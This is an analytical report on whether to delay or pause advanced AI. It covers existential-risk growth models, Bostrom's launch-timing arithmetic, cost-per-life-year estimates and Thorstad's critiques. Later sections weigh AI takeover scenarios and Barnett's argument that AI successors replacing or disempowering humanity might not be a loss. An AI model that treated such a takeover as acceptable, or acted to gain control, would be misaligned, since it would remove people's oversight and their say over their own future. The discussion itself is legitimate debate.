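Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage of technological development with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year. If this takes 200 years, the cumulative hazard, X, is 0.2 and the chance of survival is 82%. If it takes 100 years, the chance is 90%. Going faster improves the chance of survival however high the hazard rate is, provided that the rate eventually falls towards zero. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster doesn't reduce the chance of survival. Stopping is the worst option, because humanity then stays at the same hazard rate until a catastrophe happens.

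The simple model gives no reason to expect the hazard rate to fall, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up some consumption to buy safety. As people get richer, an extra purchase adds less to their lives, while the future they stand to lose becomes more valuable. The planner therefore buys little safety at first and much more later, so risk rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution. It occurs even if the planner discounts the future out of impatience.

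In the model, humanity can survive in the long term only if each doubling of consumption adds less to well-being than the previous one did, and if spending new wealth on safety can reduce risk without cutting existing consumption. The main example uses typical values from the economics literature where possible, with the others set so that the hazard rate is 0.1% today and peaks in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of surviving is then about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points, which adds roughly 1.1% to the expected value of the future. That is about 0.1% for each year skipped, the same as the yearly loss in the launch example.

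This is an argument against slowing down, but applying it to a pause on AI raises several problems. One is that it assumes a planner. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, one reader objected that countries, however rich, spend on dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that a powerful AI could have its values locked in before anyone recognised the danger, so the extra spending on safety might never come. Aschenbrenner's original paper similarly warned that if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and research soon runs into diminishing returns, it may be impossible to prevent an eventual catastrophe.

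The result also applies only when every relevant technology speeds up equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than changing the pace of all research. They also give an example in which technology makes the world more dangerous as it advances, while the policies and tools that protect people improve with calendar time, at a rate that faster growth does not change. In that case, humanity may survive if technology advances slowly enough, but too much acceleration makes catastrophe certain.

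The launch model assumes that each year of AI safety research makes a launch safer, but researchers may not be able to do ten years of work in five just because AI systems are improving twice as fast. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains how faster growth could mean fewer years at risk, but it also suggests that spending a few years developing protective technologies first could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near. The case for waiting would be weaker if AI sped up safety research as much as everything else.

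The largest gap is that the danger may come from inventing technologies rather than from having them. Another reader of the early draft imagined growth stopping for a thousand years. The model would keep the hazard rate constant, but the reader expected it to fall almost to zero because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. If so, most of the risk is transition risk, a possibility Trammell and Aschenbrenner also discuss. If each new technology carries a fixed chance of disaster, speed doesn't change the total risk, because humanity takes the same gambles sooner. If taking several gambles at once makes each one more dangerous, going faster raises the risk.

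A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* made a related objection about artificial general intelligence, arguing that rushing may be a mistake if the peak of risk is very high and still lies ahead. Faster progress would also shorten the time spent at that peak, so its height alone doesn't justify the objection. The objection works if rushing makes the peak higher or if, as the commenter also suggests, people could flatten it by spending more on safety without slowing growth.

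The 2024 version of the paper said that concern for long-term survival should typically motivate speeding up technology. The newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025), makes the more careful claim that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage from this version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, the safest rate can be finite when faster experiments carry disproportionately more risk, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. That is a good argument against stopping all technological progress forever, but it doesn't show whether AI is now advancing more slowly or more quickly than the safest rate. Slowing AI down further would make humanity less likely to survive only if it is already advancing more slowly than that rate.

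## The argument that delay costs existing lives

On the total view, a year of delay loses perhaps a billionth of the future's value, or a thousandth if the world is dangerous in the meantime. A year matters much more to people now alive, because nearly 1% of them die each year. If advanced technology could have kept them alive, each of them loses all the life they would otherwise have had.

### The two cases in the 2003 paper

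In the fourth section of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom asks what a utilitarian with a person-affecting view should do. His answer depends on whether anyone alive today will survive long enough to enjoy a mature civilisation.

If nobody now alive will live to see the great benefits of advanced technology, extinction would deprive each person of only the 40 or so years they had left. Bostrom considers this loss similar in scale to the harm from poverty, hunger and disease, and calls reducing existential risk "very important but not completely dominating". Someone deciding where to give money or time would have to consider which problem they were best placed to help with. There would be no special reason to hurry, since even on a faster schedule the benefits would come too late for anyone now alive.

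The other case is that some people now alive will survive until space is colonised, because technology advances very fast or researchers learn to reverse ageing. Bostrom doesn't claim that this is likely, but he argues that technological forecasts have been too unreliable for anyone to put the chance below about 1%. Survivors might gain a great deal from a share of the resources in space, because advanced technology might turn them into greater mental powers and longer lives, perhaps of billions of subjective years. It is unclear that these would stop being valuable at any point, whereas extra wealth today adds little to well-being once basic needs are met.

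If so, extinction deprives each person of far more than 40 years of life. Dying of old age just before the breakthrough deprives them of just as much, so to a person-affecting utilitarian it is equally important that humanity survives and that the people now alive survive with it. Where these goals conflict, the utilitarian has to weigh the risk of people dying in a catastrophe against the risk of their dying of old age.

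This version of the argument multiplies a small probability by an enormous benefit, the same step that made the larger astronomical estimates hard to trust. Bostrom's 2026 argument depends on a much smaller benefit. He assumes lives of about 1,400 years and does not count gains from space settlement.

### The death toll

Current figures are slightly higher than Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year. INED's *All countries*, a table the French demographic institute bases on United Nations projections, gives 7.7 deaths a year per 1,000 people in a world population of 8.3 billion, or about 64 million deaths a year. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) dates that population figure to 1 July 2026.

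```
deaths per year:   8.3 billion × 7.7 ÷ 1,000 = 64 million
deaths per day:    64 million ÷ 365 = 175,000
share of people:   0.77% a year
```

Bostrom's toll is 0.75% of the same population, so the difference is unimportant. StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* also projects that the death rate will rise after 2026 as the world's population gets older.

The toll includes every cause of death, and AI could not prevent all of them just by making better medicines. The age of the people who die matters too. The United Nations projects that by the late 2050s more than half of all deaths will occur at 80 or older, compared with 17% in 1995. An 85-year-old who recovers from cancer will usually die of something else within a few years. For each death to represent centuries of lost life, AI would have to stop or reverse ageing.

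### Now or never

In response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom writes that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The patient might die during surgery but has only months to live without it, and success would bring many more years in better health. Bostrom rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk.

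In Bostrom's simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left, which Bostrom gets by rounding the difference between global life expectancy (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. If it succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to about 0.07%, that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. At that rate, the average person would live for about another 1,400 years.

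A mortality hazard of m per year gives an average of 1 ÷ m years of life. Let m0 be the hazard without superintelligence and m1 the hazard after a successful launch, let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life in each case, and let x be the probability that a launch kills everyone. The two options then compare as follows.

```
never launch:               q0 ÷ m0
launch now:                 (1 − x) × q1 ÷ m1
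launching is better when:   x < 1 − (q0 × m1) ÷ (q1 × m0)
with equal quality:         x < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 = 97%
```

So launching raises life expectancy unless it is more than 97% likely to kill everyone. Bostrom also considers a much smaller benefit, in which success adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proves too hard to stop. The table's row for five extra years and the other variations below without a named source are this report's own calculations.

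| Average years left after success | Highest risk if quality is unchanged | If life is twice as good | If life is ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 45 | 11.1% | 55.6% | 91.1% |

When 1,400 years of life are at stake, the quality of those years barely affects the conclusion about delay. But if the gain in lifespan is small, the conclusion depends almost entirely on how much better life would be after superintelligence, which nobody can measure.

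Bostrom has warned that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" based on this model, although the table of thresholds in his paper is titled "Acceptable AI-risk". The model compares averages, leaving out how gains and losses are distributed among people, and it values the thousandth extra year as much as the first. It also assumes that failure is no worse than death. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of the paper objected that a near miss could leave large numbers of people in permanent servitude. If every failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the years after a success were good, the threshold would fall from 97% to 49%. Bostrom also mentions that a badly aligned superintelligence might leave some or all of us alive, which would raise the threshold.

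The model also leaves out the option of launching later. Suppose the risk today is 50% and another year of work would reduce it to 40%. Launching now gives an average of 700 years of life, compared with 40 for never launching. But waiting a year gives about 820, after allowing for the people who die in the meantime. A risk can therefore be well below the 97% threshold and still be too high to accept today.

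Comparing launch dates also requires a more careful estimate of the annual risk of death. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a constant risk of 2.5% a year, but only 0.77% of people die each year, because so many are young. The difference doesn't matter in a choice between now and never, which depends only on the total number of years. Over a short delay, however, assuming a constant 2.5% would give more than three times the actual number of deaths.

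### The cost of a pause

A pause on AI is a more realistic option than never launching, and supporters of faster development have applied the death toll to it. One such calculation, from an online debate about pausing, assumes that AI carries a 2% chance of existential catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would cut this to 1%. About 63 million people die each year, and the number may reach 74 million by 2035, so the calculation uses an average of 68 million a year. It also assumes that AI-enabled medicine could have prevented all of these deaths.

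```
deaths during a ten-year pause:   10 × 68 million = 680 million, or 8.3% of people alive
expected AI deaths averted:       1% of people alive, or about 82 million
```

On these assumptions, the pause causes about eight times as many deaths as it prevents. Even a two-year pause that halved the risk would cause 136 million deaths and prevent only 82 million.

An effective treatment for ageing would give a 90-year-old and a 20-year-old similar futures, so each would lose about the same by dying before it arrived. This answers the objection that the deaths aren't comparable because extinction kills children and young adults while ageing mostly kills the old. It is the strongest part of the argument, because people who discount the deaths of the old are usually thinking of a few more years in poor health, and the treatment would make those years longer and healthier.

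The 2% risk is the weaker part. It came from a critic who had offered 1% as a lower bound that almost anyone could accept, but personally thought each year of pausing would cut the risk by more than one percentage point. At that rate, a ten-year pause averts more than 10% of deaths and results in 8.3%, so it is worthwhile even for someone who gives future people no weight. Both sides agreed about the method but disagreed about how much a pause would reduce the risk, which the death toll doesn't measure.

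### Would it cure ageing?

Both calculations assume that advanced AI would soon stop people dying of old age. Bostrom expects superintelligence to speed up progress in biology enormously, and he describes regrowing neurons lost to Alzheimer's disease and making clogged arteries youthful again. These are things such a system might do, and they support the assumption only if it could in fact do them.

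He is more cautious about the systems that come just before superintelligence, and doubts that they would reduce deaths quickly, because many new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach people around the world. The same obstacles could slow treatments designed after a launch. Ageing therapies would be especially hard to test. A superintelligence might design one in a week, but confirming that it lets an 80-year-old live to 120 would take 40 years. Doctors could look for earlier signs that the therapy was working, and people close to death might reasonably take it without waiting for proof. Still, a launch would probably not cut mortality at once, although the simplest model assumes it would.

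A lag between launch and the arrival of treatments weakens the argument only slightly. If treatments always arrive 20 years after launch, delaying the launch by a year still delays them by a year, and tens of millions more people die before they arrive. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, a 20-year lag lowers the threshold only from 97% to about 95%. The argument would be weaker against a pause that delayed superintelligence but not medicine, for instance by restricting the most powerful general systems while specialised ones kept working on drugs. Such a pause would cause only the deaths that superintelligence could have prevented and specialised systems could not.

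Treatments might also fail to reach most people. INED reports that 41.9 of every 1,000 babies born in Africa die before their first birthday, compared with 3.2 in Europe. Doctors already know how to prevent most of those deaths, so knowing how to treat ageing would not be enough to end it everywhere. Superintelligence might make treatments very cheap, or make the world rich enough to pay for them, but it would have to do this in addition to discovering them.

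The calculation can include a low chance of success. Suppose a launch that avoids catastrophe has only a 10% chance of ending ageing and otherwise leaves people with their usual 40 years. The average is then 176 years, and launching beats never launching if the risk is below 77%. If the chance is 1%, the lowest that Bostrom thought reasonable in 2003, the threshold is still 25%. The same figures apply if the treatments are certain to work but reach only a tenth or a hundredth of people, though the average would then be a poor guide to most people's prospects.

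If we count lives, a ten-year pause loses more than it saves as long as AI has at least a 12% chance of ending ageing in time. If we count years of life, a chance of about half a percent is enough, because everyone saved from ageing gains 1,400 years. The case against the pause therefore requires little confidence that AI will end ageing, but it does require that the pause improves safety by only one percentage point. The argument based on years also requires that the later centuries of a very long life matter as much as the earlier ones.

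### Other ways to save the same people

Superintelligence may not be the only way to stop ageing, and with an alternative, fewer people would die during a delay. Bostrom gives an example in which we become confident that, even without superintelligence, the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Most people now alive could then expect to survive a 50-year delay. They would face five years at the present death rate and 45 years at a tenth of it, which is the same risk as 9.5 years at the present rate. People could plan for a longer delay before the treatment existed, as long as they were confident it would arrive.

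Another reader on LessWrong complained that Bostrom works out what would follow from such a breakthrough but never estimates how likely it is. The criticism is fair, because so much in the paper depends on the death toll. Bostrom's comments in the same discussion suggest why he does not count on a breakthrough. He says that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far and that expensive treatments would be unlikely to have much effect worldwide, though he sees some hope that AI short of superintelligence could speed up progress.

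Readers also raised cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. If it works, someone who dies during a pause might lose only time. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but he points out that hardly anyone signs up. A society that wanted a long pause and took the death toll seriously would have a reason to pay for both cryonics and research on ageing.

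### Safety as a bargain for the living

Safety remains important even if we count only existing people. Gregory Lewis (2018) tested this in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* by asking how much it would cost to save a year of life by reducing extinction risk. He ignored future generations and any chance of very long lives.

For a rough central estimate, Lewis assumed a world population of 7.6 billion with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so the average person would lose 32.5 years of life in an extinction. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly across the years, and borrowed an estimate that spending $1 billion a year would reduce this risk from 1% to 0.99%.

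```
years of life lost in an extinction:   7.6 billion × 32.5 = 247 billion
cut in one year's risk:                0.01% × 1% = 1 in a million
expected years of life saved:          about 247,000
cost per year of life:                 $1 billion ÷ 247,000 = about $4,000
```

Lewis's own model allows for uncertainty in the inputs and gives an average cost of $9,200, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. He concludes that reducing extinction risk is a worse buy than the best global health programmes but a better one than the extra healthcare that rich countries pay for. He thinks it would be suspicious if the same cause came out best on every moral view.

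Lewis warns that the result depends heavily on how large the risk is and how much it costs to reduce. A commenter on his post supposed that AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone within 50 years, and that an extra $1 billion of safety research would lower this from 10% to 9.9%. That would save a life for every $125, compared with at least $3,000 for the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets. Neither the commenter nor Lewis had measured what a billion dollars of research would achieve, so their figures are more useful for identifying what the argument must assume than for estimating the actual cost of saving a life.

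If people could live for 1,400 years, each would lose about 43 times as many years to extinction as Lewis assumed, and his average cost would fall to roughly $200 per year of life. The hope of such long lives, which makes delay seem so harmful, therefore also makes safety research much more cost-effective. Lewis was estimating the cost of a project to reduce risk, which need not delay superintelligence. Someone who wants superintelligence as soon as possible, in order to save people now alive, therefore has a strong reason to fund such a project.

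## Whether extinction by AI would lose an astronomically valuable future

On the total view, safety matters more than speed because a catastrophe would deprive humanity of an enormous future. The first premise of this argument is that the future is enormous in expectation, even after allowing for everything else that could go wrong. The second is that a catastrophe caused by AI would destroy most of that future's value. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the first premise, and Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, disputes the second. Both argue from within the total view, so its defenders can't reply that they are neglecting future people. Calculations without a named source are this report's own.

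### If the danger never ends

*High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) begins with a model in which every century of human life has the same value and the same chance, r, of ending in extinction. The expected number of further centuries is the chance of surviving one century, plus the chance of surviving two, and so on.

```
expected further centuries:  (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) ÷ r
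if r is 20%:                 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4
if r is 0.1%:                0.999 ÷ 0.001 = 999
```

Many people worried about extinction believe the risk is close to 20% per century. Ord, for example, puts existential risk by 2100 at one in six. If the risk stays at 20%, humanity can expect only four more centuries. Removing this century's risk completely would add only one century, because humanity would be sure of this one and could expect four more after it. Removing one percentage point, a twentieth of the risk, is therefore worth a twentieth of a century, or five years of life at today's level, compared with Bostrom's figure of over 10 million years for the same cut.

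In this model, pessimism about risk weakens the case for reducing it. A cut of a tenth of a percentage point is worth a hundred times more if the risk is 0.2% per century than if it is 20%. Growth raises the value of reducing risk, but less than one might hope. If the value of each century grows with the cube of time, as it might if humanity settled space in every direction, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth about 60 times the value of this century. With no growth, lowering the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth just over half the value of this century.

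*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) applies this reasoning to published estimates. Bostrom's estimate that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives assumes that humanity could live on Earth for another billion years, or ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long, the risk per century would have to be below about two in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%. People alive today can make their own century safer, but they can do little about the risk in later ones.

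Estimates for a single danger have a similar problem. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%, assuming that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. In their highest-risk model, saving a year of life costs between 13 cents and $5. When Thorstad adds a 20% risk per century from all causes together and assumes the spending affects only this century's risk, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health programmes. The same problem applies to AI safety research, because a world that avoids an AI catastrophe still faces all the other risks.

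Thorstad also objects that these estimates count the people who could live rather than those who will. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if they stabilize at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Space settlement might also be too slow to help soon. The philosopher Christian Tarsney assumed that humanity would expand at a tenth of the speed of light, and found that spending on survival was better than spending on health if extinction risk was below 1.34% per century. If settlers instead take a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on, the threshold drops to 0.145%.

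These projections are about humans, but Thorstad points out that digital minds designed to value expansion might come much closer to filling the available space. Bostrom's largest estimates are already counts of digital minds.

### A dangerous period that ends

Thorstad thinks the best reply is that the danger is temporary. Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation acquires the power to destroy itself before it learns to manage that power. If the risk then falls to a very low level, surviving the present century makes a very long future possible.

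Reducing the risk of extinction is worth much more if the dangerous period is short. *High risk, low reward* compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same chance on each day of a year. Either can expect a long and happy life if they survive. The first person should spend heavily on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, measured in centuries of present-day value.

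| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

(At one point the paper's text gives 160 for a later risk of 0.1%, but its formula gives 16.) The reply therefore works only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low.

Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting this and finds none of them convincing. The first is that humanity will grow wiser, but neither Sagan nor Ord explains why wisdom should increase so much or so soon. The second is Aschenbrenner's argument that richer societies spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that the danger in Aschenbrenner's model comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists think it comes from technology. He adds that safety technology can itself be dangerous, since equipment that can deflect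 an asteroid away from Earth can also send one towards it. The third reason is that people will spread to other planets. This would protect them from natural disasters, which Ord thinks have a one in 10,000 chance of ending humanity's prospects this century. It would protect them much less from the larger dangers, because a superintelligence that had taken over Earth could also reach other planets.

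A footnote sets aside the possibility that matters most for AI, that AI itself might end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. Binder's launch model assumed something like this. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give reasons to doubt it in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They expect AIs doing research to make a century of technological progress in less than a decade, bringing new weapons of mass destruction and the risk that whoever controls superintelligence will seize power. An aligned superintelligence, with the goals its makers intended, could solve some of these problems. Others would arise before it existed, or would need institutions set up in advance. If they are right, the dangerous period might be short but still contain many dangers.

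But the reply doesn't require confidence that the danger will end. Suppose someone thinks there is a 99% chance that the risk will stay at 20% per century forever, and a 1% chance that it will fall to one in a million after this century.

```
risk stays high:   0.99 × 4 centuries                = 4 centuries
risk falls:        0.01 × 0.8 × 1,000,000 centuries  = 8,000 centuries
```

This is a strong answer to Thorstad, whose models treat the level of risk as known. But it is a little uncomfortable, because nearly all the value comes from a possibility that the person is 99% sure is false.

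### Tiny chances of enormous value

The calculation that works for a 1% chance also works for a tiny one, such as one in a trillion, if the future is large enough. Someone who maximises expected value would have to let a million people die of malaria for such a tiny chance of securing 10⁵⁴ years of life. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. The usual caricature is a stranger who asks for your wallet and promises 10⁵⁰ happy lives in return. He is almost certainly lying, but if your trust in him doesn't shrink as fast as his promises grow, he can always promise enough to give handing over the wallet a higher expected value than keeping it.

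One response is to ignore any probability below some cutoff, such as one in a million. But suppose a factory's pollution gives each of a billion people a one in two million chance of dying. Each person's chance is below the cutoff, yet about 500 people will die. We could add up the chances before applying the cutoff, but then our decision depends on how we group the risks.

Another way out is to limit the value an outcome can have, so that 10⁵⁴ years of life count for hardly more than 10²⁰. This deals with the stranger, but it gives up the astronomical estimates' assumption that value keeps adding up. It also means that saving a village would matter less if distant galaxies were already full of happy people, which is hard to believe.

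Defenders of expected value also point out a difficulty for anyone who rejects gambles on tiny chances of enormous benefits. Suppose you can exchange a guaranteed benefit to others for a 99% chance of one ten times as large. That seems worth doing, and so does each further exchange that makes the benefit ten times larger and multiplies its probability by 0.99. After 2,000 exchanges, you have about a one in 500 million chance of an unimaginably large benefit. If this gamble is worse than the original guarantee, at least one exchange must have been a mistake, but none looks like one. Many people will still feel surer that the final gamble is bad than that every exchange was good.

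This objection doesn't undermine a decision that changes the risk by a whole percentage point. People insure their houses against much smaller chances, and a government considering a pause on AI might reasonably think it could change the odds that much. The objection is stronger against someone who gives $100 to a safety charity because it might save 10⁵⁴ years of life. It also matters if the vast future is itself very unlikely. A cautious person could leave out the vast future and see how much of the case for delay remains.

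### How short a future would make delay costly

Quite a lot remains. Thorstad mostly compares reducing risk with buying bed nets, and the size of the future is crucial to that comparison. For a delay, the number of people per century cancels out, as it did in Bostrom's calculation, and only the length of the future matters. The table assumes a constant risk from causes other than AI and treats the years of delay as worthless, which overstates the loss from delaying.

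| Permanent risk per century | Expected length of the future | Share lost by a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 450 years | 2.2% |
| 1% | 10,000 years | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 years | 0.01% |
| 1 in a million | 100 million years | 0.00001% |

(The first row is slightly longer than four centuries because it includes the part of the last century before the catastrophe.)

If a catastrophe is otherwise unlikely, the last column also shows roughly how many percentage points the delay must cut from the risk from AI. With a permanent risk of 1% per century, the expected future is 100,000 times shorter than the billion years in Bostrom's calculation, yet a ten-year delay still needs to cut the risk from AI by only a tenth of a percentage point. A one-point cut is no longer enough if the expected future is shorter than about 1,000 years, which requires a permanent risk of nearly 10% per century.

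Waiting can make sense even in Thorstad's most pessimistic case. In the earlier launch example, the chance of an AI catastrophe started at 20% and fell by a tenth of its level each year. If other dangers also carried a 20% risk per century, the best wait would be about 21 years. That is far shorter than the 160 years implied by Bostrom's estimate, but longer than most proposed pauses.

The hope that the danger will end helps less here than it did against Thorstad. It makes the future enormous again, but if a successful launch ends the danger, every year of delay adds another dangerous year. At a risk of 20% per century, each of those years loses 0.22% of the future's value, however large the future is.

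The number of people matters again once the deaths of those now alive go into the sum. By Bostrom's figures, about 620 million people die in ten years. Suppose that launching now would have saved them all. A one-point cut saves a hundredth of everyone who would otherwise live, so it makes up for those deaths only if present and future people together number at least 62 billion. With ten billion people per century and a permanent 1% risk, there would be about a trillion, which is plenty. But on Geruso and Spears's projection there would be at most 38 billion, and the delay would have to cut the risk by about 1.6 points. Someone who counts only people now alive would require nearly eight. (These figures treat all lives as equally long. If launching now would give the 620 million much longer lives than people born later, the requirement would rise.)

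### Whether AI successors would be worth less

The other premise is that an AI catastrophe would destroy the future's value. Barnett argued in 2025 that human extinction by AI would not necessarily do so. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to build a civilisation among the stars, but AIs that killed everyone would still be there and might build one as large as ours would have been. Bostrom defines existential risk in terms of intelligent life that began on Earth, which would include these AIs.

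Barnett thinks it would be terrible for everyone now alive to die. But he compares AIs taking over afterwards to the ordinary succession of generations, in which everyone alive eventually dies and others take over. A utilitarian who counts all well-being equally has no reason to care which species enjoys it, so a utilitarian case for delay needs evidence that the AIs' civilisation would be worse than ours. Barnett thinks such a case is possible, but says that supporters of delay rarely provide this evidence. He suspects that many of them are attached to the human species itself.

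The most obvious reply is that AIs might have no experiences, in which case their civilisation would contain no well-being. Barnett answers that many people in this debate accept functionalism, the theory that a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. On that theory, advanced AIs could well be conscious. Anyone who relies on Bostrom's 10⁵⁴ years has already accepted that computers can support lives worth living. Still, someone could consistently believe that a detailed copy of a human brain would have experiences but doubt that an AI trained to do office work would.

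Doubt about whether the AIs' future would be as valuable as humanity's is enough to keep the stakes of extinction high. Let q be the expected value of the AIs' future as a share of the value of the future that humans would have had.

```
share of value lost in an AI takeover:    1 − q
value of a one-point cut in that risk:    0.01 × (1 − q)
if q is 0.5:    the cut is worth 5 million years of delay, not 10 million
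if q is 0.99:   the cut is worth 100,000 years
```

If each year of delay loses as little as Bostrom estimates, even a small expected difference in value between the two futures justifies a ten-year delay. If other dangers add a yearly loss of 0.1%, a ten-year delay loses about 1% of the future's value. To make up for that, the delay has to cut the takeover risk by two percentage points if q is 0.5, instead of one if q is 0. If q is above 1, then on the total view a takeover would be an improvement and preventing it would be a mistake.

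Another reply is that AIs might not want anything that makes a future good. The standard example is an AI that turns all available matter into paperclips. Barnett makes his case more fully in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, where he says this stereotype is much of the reason people place a low value on a future run by AIs. He expects real systems to have complex preferences, because people train them on human data and have economic reasons to make them more like persons.

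His critics argue that a civilisation produces far more well-being per unit of computing power when someone is trying to produce it than when it is a by-product of work, and this argument doesn't depend on the paperclip example. One commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that altruistic humans could buy unused computing power from people who don't care about it, even if altruists held only 10% of human resources. Suppose, purely for illustration, that deliberate use produces 1,000 times as much value as incidental use.

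```
humans in control:   10% × 1,000 + 90% × 1 = 101
AIs in control:                   100% × 1 = 1
```

The AIs' future would then be worth about 1% as much. But if AIs also devoted 10% of their resources to well-being, the two futures would be equally good, and if they devoted 20%, theirs would be better. So the dispute is about whether humans or AIs would devote a larger share of their resources to what matters. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to a post on the same question, said that it mostly missed the considerations that matter to a utilitarian who cares about scale. He thinks such a utilitarian should want to keep resources out of the hands of unaligned AIs, but he didn't argue for this in his reply.

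Barnett and his critics also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. One critic said that Barnett was making a very strong claim in giving human and AI civilisations comparable value, and that he could not shift the burden by accusing others of speciesism. Another argued that future humans will share our biology and culture, so their values are likely to be closer to ours than an AI's would be. Barnett replied that values close to ours are not necessarily good by an impartial standard, and that an AI civilisation could turn out better or worse. Because he thinks nobody knows which, he would suspend judgement about the far future and decide by the effects on people alive today, which he thinks favour developing advanced AI sooner.

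Someone who maximises expected value cannot easily suspend judgement about whose future would be better. If the stakes are astronomical, they have sufficient reason to delay given a 51% chance that the humans' future would be better and a 49% chance that the AIs' would be better by as much. Barnett objects that we would constantly change course if we acted on such fragile estimates. That worry is sensible, but it applies just as much to the original argument for safety.

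A better reply to Barnett is that the decision to hand power to AIs can wait. If humans stay in control and later conclude that AIs would do more good, they can hand power to AIs they have chosen carefully, but if they lose control, they probably can't take it back. Barnett responds that delay might instead entrench human values, which could be worse. He would be right if people never reconsidered, so the value of waiting depends on whether they would.

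### Takeover without extinction

An AI takeover might also leave people alive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the common view that failed alignment would permanently disempower humanity, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of short posts, Barnett doubts that AIs with different goals from ours would need to seize power. He expects them to trade with people, and thinks their effect on humans might well be positive.

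The two ways of counting respond very differently to these possibilities.

| What happens | Loss to people now alive | Loss on the total view |
|---|---|---|
| AIs kill everyone and create nothing of value | Total | Nearly total |
| AIs kill everyone and build a civilisation as good as ours would have been | Total | Small |
| People live well on Earth, and AIs waste everything else | Small | Nearly total |
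| People live well, and so do the AIs | Small | Small |

Someone with the total view would regard the comfortable outcome in the third row as almost as bad as extinction. Bostrom estimates that the nearby supercluster could support 10²³ biological humans at once, so ten billion people on Earth would be a ten-trillionth of the possible population. But if the human future was going to be as small as Geruso and Spears project, the survivors would keep most of it.

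For people now alive, the value of a delay depends on how many takeovers kill everyone and how the survivors live in the others. In the earlier example, a ten-year delay that cut the risk of everyone dying from 10% to 9% saved about 74 million lives but lost 620 million. If those percentages are instead the risk of a takeover, and only half of all takeovers kill everyone, the delay saves about 37 million. The case for waiting is weaker still if the survivors also get the new medicine. If the AIs keep it from them, the survivors lose the centuries of extra life that a good launch would have given them. Permanent servitude could be worse than death, in which case preventing it might justify a longer delay than preventing extinction would.

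## Whose interests count, and who may accept the risk

Every calculation of how much a delay harms people now alive leaves out children who will be born next year. A failed AI launch in 2035 would kill them along with everyone else, so leaving them out needs a reason, and that reason depends on which person-affecting view one holds.

Presentism, the narrowest view, counts only people alive when the decision is made. Necessitarianism counts everyone who will exist whatever we choose, including those not yet born. A more inclusive view counts everyone who will ever exist, but denies that coming into existence is a benefit. On that view, we should make sure that any future people have good lives, but we have no reason to bring them into existence.

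Only presentism explicitly excludes future people, but the other two views give them little weight in practice, because large choices change who gets born. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Suppose a couple in Lagos will have a daughter in 2033 if superintelligence launches in 2030. If governments delay the launch until 2040, the couple will conceive a month later and have a son instead. The son will grow up without the medicine the daughter would have had, but he would not have existed if the launch had been early. A necessitarian leaves out both children, since whether each one exists depends on what we choose. The inclusive view counts the son, but on that view he has no complaint about the delay as long as his life is worth living.

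Future people matter much more on the inclusive view if their lives would be worse than never existing. Most people who hold this view think that creating a miserable person harms that person, but that creating a happy person does not benefit them. They would therefore count every future victim if a failed launch led to ages of suffering, but only the people killed if it led to extinction. A small risk of lasting misery could matter more to them than a large risk of extinction.

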